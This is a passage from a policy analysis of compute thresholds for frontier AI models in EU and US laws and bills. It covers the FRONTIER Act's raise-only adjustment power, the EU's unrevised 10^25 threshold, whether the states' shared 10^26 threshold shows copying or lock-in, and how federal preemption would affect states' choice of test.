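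The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though its criteria for setting them could support either change. The Under Secretary must choose the level best calculated to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out those whose activities do not. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are often a reason to lower the number. Under this bill, they could only be a reason not to raise it.

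Suppose a model trained in 2027 with 2 × 10^26 operations is the first that can help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack. If better methods cut the compute needed for that ability by a factor of three each year, developers could build an equally dangerous model with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^25 in 2029. Only the 2027 model would be a frontier model under the bill.

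The Under Secretary could not use the threshold to cover those successors, even after concluding that they presented a catastrophic risk. Congress would have to pass a new law. In the same situation, the European Commission could lower its threshold or designate models individually without changing it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model does not provide for individual designation. States might not be able to regulate the models either, depending on how courts read the bill's limits on state law.

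An increase might also be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a dangerous model then appeared at 3 × 10^26, the obvious remedy would be to repeal the regulation, which would return the threshold to 10^26. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but a developer could argue that the Under Secretary has the power only to raise the threshold. Even a successful repeal could not lower it below 10^26.

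A one-way power would assure small developers that an official could not suddenly bring them under the law, and it would leave any expansion of the law's reach to Congress. It also makes sense for the dollar amounts, because inflation gradually makes a fixed revenue or spending test cover smaller companies. The case is weaker for compute, because nobody can know whether larger training runs or better algorithms will matter more.

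| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute number | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When necessary; normally three to six months for objections |
| SB 53 (California) | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice every year, starting by January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Probably only the legislature | Up or down | Whenever it passes a new bill |
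| SB 315 (Illinois) | The General Assembly, unless an agency has an express power | Up or down | Whenever it passes a new bill |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress | Up or down | Recommendations every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years; at least 180 days before a change takes effect |

### How to keep a threshold up to date

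Erben and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for revising a threshold in a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study gives the views of outside experts and is not Commission policy. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year so that it would keep covering about 10 to 20 models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly.

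They expected the number of models above 10^25 to grow quickly but could not predict by how much. Their forecast ranges for August 2025 to August 2026 ran from 25 models to 2,007. At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covered, how much more capable recent models had become, and whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute.

The regulator would also have to plan for growth until the next review. Frontier training compute was then doubling roughly every six months. Suppose the regulator wants to cover 15 models, and the fifteenth-largest took 10^26 operations to train. Six months later, that figure might be 2 × 10^26. A threshold just below 10^26 would by then cover more than 15 models, while one just below 2 × 10^26 would cover fewer than 15 at first. More frequent reviews would reduce this error.

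The study compares three ways to make the adjustments:

- **A formula** could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, much like the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning considered. Companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. If one announced a run of 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and release every model below that, perhaps including some of the company's own.
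- **Reviews on fixed dates** would leave time to consult industry and experts. Developers could time their projects around them, however, and a breakthrough might come just after a review.
- **Continuous assessment** by a permanent expert body could respond faster. It would need more staff and would leave developers less sure of what was coming.

Erben and colleagues leaned toward continuous assessment, because a permanent staff would build up expertise and could follow trends between reviews. To make it more predictable, they suggested publishing non-binding forecasts of the threshold. A training run typically lasts two to six months, so without warning, the rules could change during one. They also thought a minimum period between changes could be combined with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

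The study treats lowering the threshold as a last resort. A lower number would bring in many older models that pose little risk, so the authors preferred to deal with smaller dangerous models in other ways, such as the Commission's power to designate them. The FRONTIER Act similarly favors higher numbers, but the study's approach depends on the designation power and would still allow a reduction if other tools failed.

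The study made two assumptions that may not continue to hold. The first was that training compute would keep growing faster than algorithms improved. The second was that developers would keep training larger models instead of improving existing ones with later training that uses little compute. The study found no sign yet of a shift to the latter approach, but said it would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. DeepSeek's gain from V3 to R1, with only about 6 percent more compute, suggests that this shift may already have begun.

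Reviewing the thresholds every six months, as proposed, would also be difficult under the EU's procedure. The Commission needs time to consult and draft each change, and Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object and can take six. The Commission might have to start reconsidering a threshold before the last change had taken effect. Publishing forecasts, as the study suggests, would help because the Commission could propose a number for the conditions it expected by the time the change took effect.

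The Commission should have better information than outsiders, because developers must report compute estimates when they notify it of a model, but those estimates still need checking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute.

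### The attempt to revise 10^25

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The article appeared on July 30, three days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A higher threshold could well have helped the Paris company Mistral, whose first Mistral Large was among the models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^25.

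Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption, although Article 52 already let developers contest their classification. Support for a revision therefore extended beyond the two governments' commercial interests, but Bertuzzi did not report that Bengio wanted a higher number.

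The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives on an update to the threshold at a European AI Board meeting on September 18, 2025. It is unclear whether the briefing took place. The Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. This was practical because a delegated act did not require Parliament and the Council to negotiate a new text.

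An internal Commission note from early February 2026, seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models were first on the list. The Commission gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, probably those in Annex XIII that it uses to designate models.

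These priorities suggest that officials were more willing to reconsider the number than to develop the tests that could supplement it. Reviewing a number is simpler, but it does not commit anyone to changing it. On April 9, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He described a tension between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable, with enforcement due to begin in August.

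Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council were amending other parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a simplification law. The Commission had wanted to keep the threshold separate from that law. Parliament approved an agreed text on June 16, 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on July 27.

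The omnibus did not amend Article 51. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which marks every change the omnibus made, shows none in Article 51. The omnibus did amend Article 97, but only to add delegated powers on other subjects. The omnibus also requires the EU to give adequate resources to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. More staff could weaken one argument for a higher threshold, since Erben and colleagues based their proposal partly on how many models the office could examine.

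Six days later, on August 2, the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission began enforcing the systemic-risk duties with the same compute threshold that negotiators had agreed in December 2023.

The Commission has not publicly explained why it left the threshold unchanged. Predictability may have been one reason, because changing the threshold in the months before August would have altered which developers had to comply just as enforcement was about to start. Developers of older models above 10^25 could also contest their classification, so raising the threshold was less urgent.

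Events in 2026 may then have made it harder to justify covering fewer models. The civil society letter in November cited the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and AI systems that had attacked European computer systems. That month the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. The incidents were not a strong argument against raising the threshold to 10^26, because the largest developers would probably stay above it, but they could have made any relaxation look badly timed.

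The AI Board met again on November 18, 2026, fourteen months after the planned briefing. Uuk's summary of the meeting lists an update on technological developments but no proposal to revise the threshold. In early December, the threshold was still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it. Even if it adopted one before the end of the year, the new threshold would normally not take effect before March 2027.

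## Do shared numbers make it harder for one regulator to choose a different test?

Sharing the 10^26 threshold has probably made it slightly harder for any one state to change, but the number seems to have spread mostly because reusing it saved drafters work. A federal law that displaced the states' definitions would constrain states much more, but Congress has not passed one.

### Three explanations for a repeated number

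Drafters in different places may reason independently from the same evidence and arrive at the same number. They may also copy an existing definition because writing a new one takes time and expertise. Lock-in occurs only in a third case, when drafters want a different number but feel unable to depart from the one that other legislatures use.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Independent reasoning | Drafters explain the number, word it in their own way and change it when the evidence changes |
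| Copying | Wording matches down to odd phrases, few drafters explain the number, and they depart from the template where they have views of their own |
| Constraint | Someone prefers a different number and gives it up because it would not match other laws |

Independent reasoning by regulators explains the 2023 thresholds fairly well. The White House and the EU's negotiators both seem to have started from the models of the day and chosen the powers of ten on either side of GPT-4's estimated compute. Independent reasoning is a poor explanation for later laws, because the number stayed the same while the justification changed. Senator Wiener defended 10^26 in 2024 on the grounds that it lay above every existing model, and the justification in his 2025 bill was that it captured the current frontier. If the number had followed from the evidence, it should have moved when the frontier did.

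Drafters like powers of ten, so two who independently wanted a threshold between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 might both write 10^26. Shared wording, such as a frontier developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet "the technical specifications", is stronger evidence than a shared number that one drafter copied another.

That shared wording comes from copying, as two Massachusetts bills show. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1909* (2025), filed that January, took language from California's SB 1047, including "covered model" and a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 less than four months earlier. The docket's successor, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630*, instead repeated the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer from California's SB 53, along with that bill's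 sentence on counting compute.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found that Congress also took parts of the Great American AI Act's transparency section "almost verbatim" from SB 53 (Bullock, 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*).

Drafters rarely admit to copying a number, but Anthropic did so for a harm threshold, not a compute threshold. The state laws define a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of the harm, which must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion. Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill in 2026. When critics called them too high, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that they were "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and that it was probably time to reconsider them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable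 and Troubling*). He did not suggest that California's figures had prevented the company from choosing different ones.

Evidence that shared numbers constrain regulators is harder to find. There seems to be no public account of an American legislator who proposed a different general compute threshold and withdrew it for the sake of uniformity. That absence is weak evidence against this constraint, because a sponsor who expected to lose might never have made the proposal. New York and Massachusetts are the closest examples of what happens when drafters have an alternative available.

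### New York gives up its own scoping tests

New York's legislature chose its own cost tests in June 2025, but the chapter amendment removed them. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's own provisions, including a requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

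Bores kept much less on scope, where California's definitions replaced New York's almost entirely. Because the governor insisted on alignment with California, New York lost a scoping test that its legislature had already passed. This is the strongest evidence that another state's law can limit a legislature's choice.

Both versions of the act used 10^26, so the amendment is not evidence that anyone felt obliged to keep that number. Hochul may also have preferred California's tests on their merits. Alignment did not weaken every part of the law. The original RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the amendment lowered the casualty figure to California's 50.

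### Massachusetts borrows the dollar figures but not 10^25

In 2026, Representative Cusack of Braintree offered *Amendment #166 to H5562* in the Massachusetts Legislature. The amendment kept the compute threshold at 10^26 but used the same dollar tests as Anthropic's June proposal, which were over $500 million a year in revenue from AI or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Anthropic had paired those tests with a threshold of 10^25.

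The amendment's drafters very probably worked from Anthropic's proposal or something based on it. Both texts require a risk report about every six months, and in both the report is meant to let readers "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with full information. So the drafters had probably seen the 10^25 threshold and chosen not to use it.

Copying could explain this. The amendment uses SB 53 as its base, down to the title "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", and the drafters may have edited only the parts they cared about. They may also have felt constrained, if they expected a lower compute number to attract opposition. They have not explained the choice publicly.

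California, New York and Illinois all use the same test of $500 million in total revenue. The amendment replaced that test but kept the 10^26 compute threshold. A state that simply wanted to match the others should have kept both, so there must have been another reason to keep 10^26, perhaps the difficulty of arguing for a different technical figure.

The House passed its bill without any AI provisions, so this combination of tests did not become law.

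### What a second test costs a developer

If two laws count compute in the same way but use different thresholds, the second threshold adds almost no work for a developer, who needs only one estimate to tell which laws apply. A company whose model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train can see that it is above 10^25 and below 10^26.

Complying takes more work when laws count different operations, because the company needs a separate total for each. It takes still more when a law measures something other than compute. If one state used compute, another a cyber benchmark and a third the number of users, a developer would need three kinds of evidence, some of which it could collect only after training. Shared numbers therefore discourage regulators from switching to a different kind of test more than they discourage them from choosing a compute number other than 10^26.

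Companies may also object to a lower threshold because it would bring them under the law. That burden would exist even if every state adopted the lower number together. The companies with the most at stake are those whose largest models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations is covered at either threshold, so it has little reason of its own to care which one a state picks.

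Developers already work under different thresholds in Europe and America, and this has not made either system unworkable. But companies may expect more consistency within one country.

### Companies ask states to match each other

The clearest pressure for uniformity comes from OpenAI. While Illinois was considering SB 315, the company endorsed the three state laws' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard by passing matching laws, without waiting for Congress.

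Illinois kept the shared scope but added a yearly outside audit that neither California nor New York required. An audit costs a large developer far more than comparing its compute total with a second threshold. If companies could accept the audit, they could probably have accepted a different threshold. Legislators may still have found the audit easier to add, because it affected only companies that the template already covered, while a lower threshold would have created new opponents.

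OpenAI then treated the Illinois law as the standard for others. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill requiring independent reviews of frontier models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. OpenAI wanted the state to match Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, said inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). In letters to lawmakers that August, the company warned against "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

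The reported complaints are about the Massachusetts reviews. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. Although these complaints don't concern the compute threshold, a company that wants every state to copy Illinois is in effect asking for 10^26 too.

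A shared standard can also change. The template did not require audits in 2025, but a year later OpenAI was recommending a version that did. If California adopted a new compute number and the large developers accepted it, those developers might press other states to adopt it, much as they now press Massachusetts to follow Illinois.

AI companies are also divided. Google joined OpenAI in opposing the Massachusetts provisions, while Anthropic supported them. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 in 2025, with reservations about its scope. It listed the 10^26 test among the areas where it wanted lawmakers to build on the bill, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. A company that values the rest of a law can thus help spread a number it would like to change.

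The two chambers were still negotiating the Massachusetts bill in early December, with a deadline of January 5, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The delay is weak evidence of industry pressure, because twelve bills were waiting for the chambers to agree.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

Legislators who keep 10^26 can point to the laws that already use it, but anyone who proposes another number has to explain why it is better and justify the change for every company it would newly cover or exempt. A dispute over a federal draft in October 2026 is one example.

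On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, soon criticized its scope in a post, asking whether 10^25 was "still the frontier" and predicting that the "Anthropic-written" bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

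Sacks was right about the authorship, since Cimino confirmed that the draft put the ideas in Anthropic's June framework into legislative language. The 10^25 threshold also matches that framework, as summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The main news accounts of the leaked text do not mention its compute threshold, so the figure is likely but less certain than the authorship.

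Sacks's prediction depends on whether the draft also kept the framework's revenue and spending tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the June proposal, with those tests, would have covered only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. A startup with $40 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have had no duties under it, however much compute it used. More companies would meet the tests as the industry grew, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually", but a company earning $500 million a year from AI is no longer a small startup.

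On November 30, Sacks again addressed the subject, saying that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. He also said the costs would hit smaller developers hardest, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Epoch AI's largest public estimate is 5 × 10^26, so his figure is plausible, though nobody outside the companies can check it. If he is right, the states' threshold of 10^26 is also only a tenth of what leading models use.

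In these reported remarks, Sacks objected to 10^25 because of the companies it might cover, not because it differed from the number in state law. He would presumably have made the same argument if no state had adopted 10^26, so the episode is better evidence of resistance to a lower threshold than of attachment to a shared one.

Safety advocates criticized the draft from the other side, but they also said little about compute in the published accounts. They objected that evaluators could certify themselves, that the government would struggle to block a dangerous model, and that the bill would displace state laws. The lower threshold had a prominent opponent but no equally visible defender. In such a debate, an existing number can stay in place without anyone making a good case for it.

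### How preemption would fix the test

A federal law could take the choice of test away from states altogether. Its effect on which models states can regulate depends on whether it preempts state law only for the models it covers or for a wider group.

If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations and displaced state rules only for models above it, California could still write rules for a model trained with 5 × 10^25. If Congress kept that threshold but displaced state rules for all AI models, the developer of that model would have no federal duties and California could not impose its own.

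The Great American AI Act was closer to the second approach. Its June 2026 draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". That includes models below 10^26. Generally applicable laws and some rules on what happens after deployment would have stayed in force, but a state that wanted to regulate how developers trained or tested smaller models would probably have had to wait.

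Courts might disagree about how far that clause reaches. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no firm precedent. Some commentators thought the clause would displace only the three state frontier laws and others like them, but he doubts that a court would read it so narrowly.

A compute threshold can become seriously outdated in three years. States could see better algorithms give dangerous abilities to models below it and still be unable to set a lower one.

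Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft would also have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. He argues that only Congress could then have strengthened the rules, because the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The company's June framework had been more flexible, recommending that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and that Congress preempt state law only narrowly and only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's preemption language.

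Preemption could also make the test easier to change, because Congress or an agency could update a single national test, whereas three states would each have to pass a bill. That benefit depends on someone having the power to change the test in either direction, but the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the compute number and not lower it.

This form of lock-in is still only a possibility, so it cannot explain why three states chose the same number. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to attach preemption to defense legislation also failed. The next federal bill might not use the states' definitions. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were working on a bill aimed at catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, but its text was not yet public.

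### The European number persisted without copies

The EU's 10^25 threshold has lasted about as long as the American 10^26, even though governments and experts pressed for the EU to revise it. No other major frontier AI law uses 10^25, and the American investment rule with the same figure serves a different purpose. If shared use keeps a threshold in place, the EU's should have been easier to change.

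The EU's 10^25 threshold must have persisted for reasons other than being shared with other regulators. The Commission has no deadline for revising it, and a poorly chosen threshold does less harm when officials can correct individual cases. Similar inertia could have kept 10^26 in place even if only California had adopted it.

The comparison is imperfect because the two numbers persisted in different ways. The European threshold of 10^25 stayed in force while nobody amended it. American drafters had to write 10^26 into each new law and could have chosen something else each time. Those repeated choices could have come from copying, but not from inertia within one institution.

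Other American decisions count against strong lock-in. Drafters changed the developer tests several times, and the June 2026 executive order used a classified capability test instead of compute. The order is limited evidence, though, because it created a voluntary process alongside the state laws and did not replace their definitions.

CSIS compared nine state, international and company frameworks and found that they set largely similar expectations for developers, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks, but differ in which developers and models they cover. The shared 10^26 threshold is therefore mainly an American exception to a general lack of agreement on scope.

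### A shared benefit and a shared mistake

A shared threshold makes the law more predictable for developers and lets regulators compare incident reports across states. If California and New York use different thresholds, one state might receive more reports only because its law covers more models.

The disadvantage is that every state misses the same models. Suppose each of three states has a 30 percent chance of setting a threshold that excludes a particular dangerous model. If all three copy one number, there is a 30 percent chance that none of them covers it. If they choose independently, the chance is:

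0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 3 percent

Real legislatures would rely on much of the same evidence, so the true benefit of choosing separately would be smaller. Separate choices would also cover more harmless models. If each of three states independently had a 30 percent chance of covering a particular harmless model, the chance that at least one covered it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

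Because the state laws mainly require disclosure, covering a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one. Anyone can read a published safety framework, so if a single state adopted a broader test, the public and regulators everywhere would have more information.

That makes the case for identical scoping tests weaker than the case for identical forms and deadlines. States could agree on a common reporting format, which would save developers work, while one of them tried a lower threshold or a different test. CSIS describes the states as laboratories for AI legislation, and Illinois is acting as one by testing audits. But the three states use the same scoping test, so they will learn little about how another threshold would perform.

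### Raising, lowering, replacing or adding

For a developer that operates nationwide, the lowest threshold in any state determines whether it has at least some duties. With thresholds T₁, T₂ and T₃ in three states:

T(effective) = min(T₁, T₂, T₃)

If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model at 3 × 10^26 would still have duties in New York and Illinois. It would no longer have to meet requirements specific to California's law, but it would still need a safety framework if it met the revenue test. It would get full relief only if the other two states also raised their thresholds.

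One state can widen the effective scope of regulation by lowering its threshold, even if no other state acts. If California moved to 10^25, a developer with a model at 4 × 10^25 would have to comply there. Raising the threshold in one state would not narrow the effective scope unless other states raised theirs too. Lowering is politically harder, though, because it gives newly covered companies a reason to fight the bill, while raising releases companies from the rules.

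| Change | Would it work if one state acted alone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the compute number | Only partly, since other states' laws still apply | Other states have to follow |
| Lower the compute number | Yes | Opposition from newly covered developers |
| Replace compute with a capability test | Yes, within that state's law | Developers cannot know the result before training |
| Add a condition that a covered developer must also meet | Only partly, since other states' laws still apply | Some dangerous models or developers escape |
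| Add another way for a model to be covered | Yes | Uncertainty and opposition from newly covered developers |

Replacing the number with a different kind of test would be hardest. A legislature would have to design the test, find someone to run it and rewrite any duties that begin during training. Developers would still have to count compute for every other state.

Adding a second test avoids much of this work. American legislators have repeatedly added revenue tests joined to the compute threshold by "and", which make a law or its heavier duties apply to fewer companies. A test joined by "or" would cover some models below the compute threshold, and the states have so far rejected this kind. California removed SB 1047's coverage of models that performed as well as those above the threshold, and New York removed its coverage of distilled models.

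A revenue test joined to the compute threshold by "and" could never bring in a capable model below that threshold, such as Kimi K2.5, because a model would still have to meet the threshold to be covered. A capability test joined by "or" could cover such a model without changing 10^26 for anyone else. The EU already has something like this in the Commission's power to designate models. Anthropic has also suggested that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

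California may soon provide a better test of lock-in than any of these cases. Its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. If the department proposed a lower number or an "or" test and legislators refused because New York and Illinois still used 10^26 alone, that would be a clear case of lock-in. If California made the change and the other two states then adopted it, copying would explain the shared number better than lock-in would.
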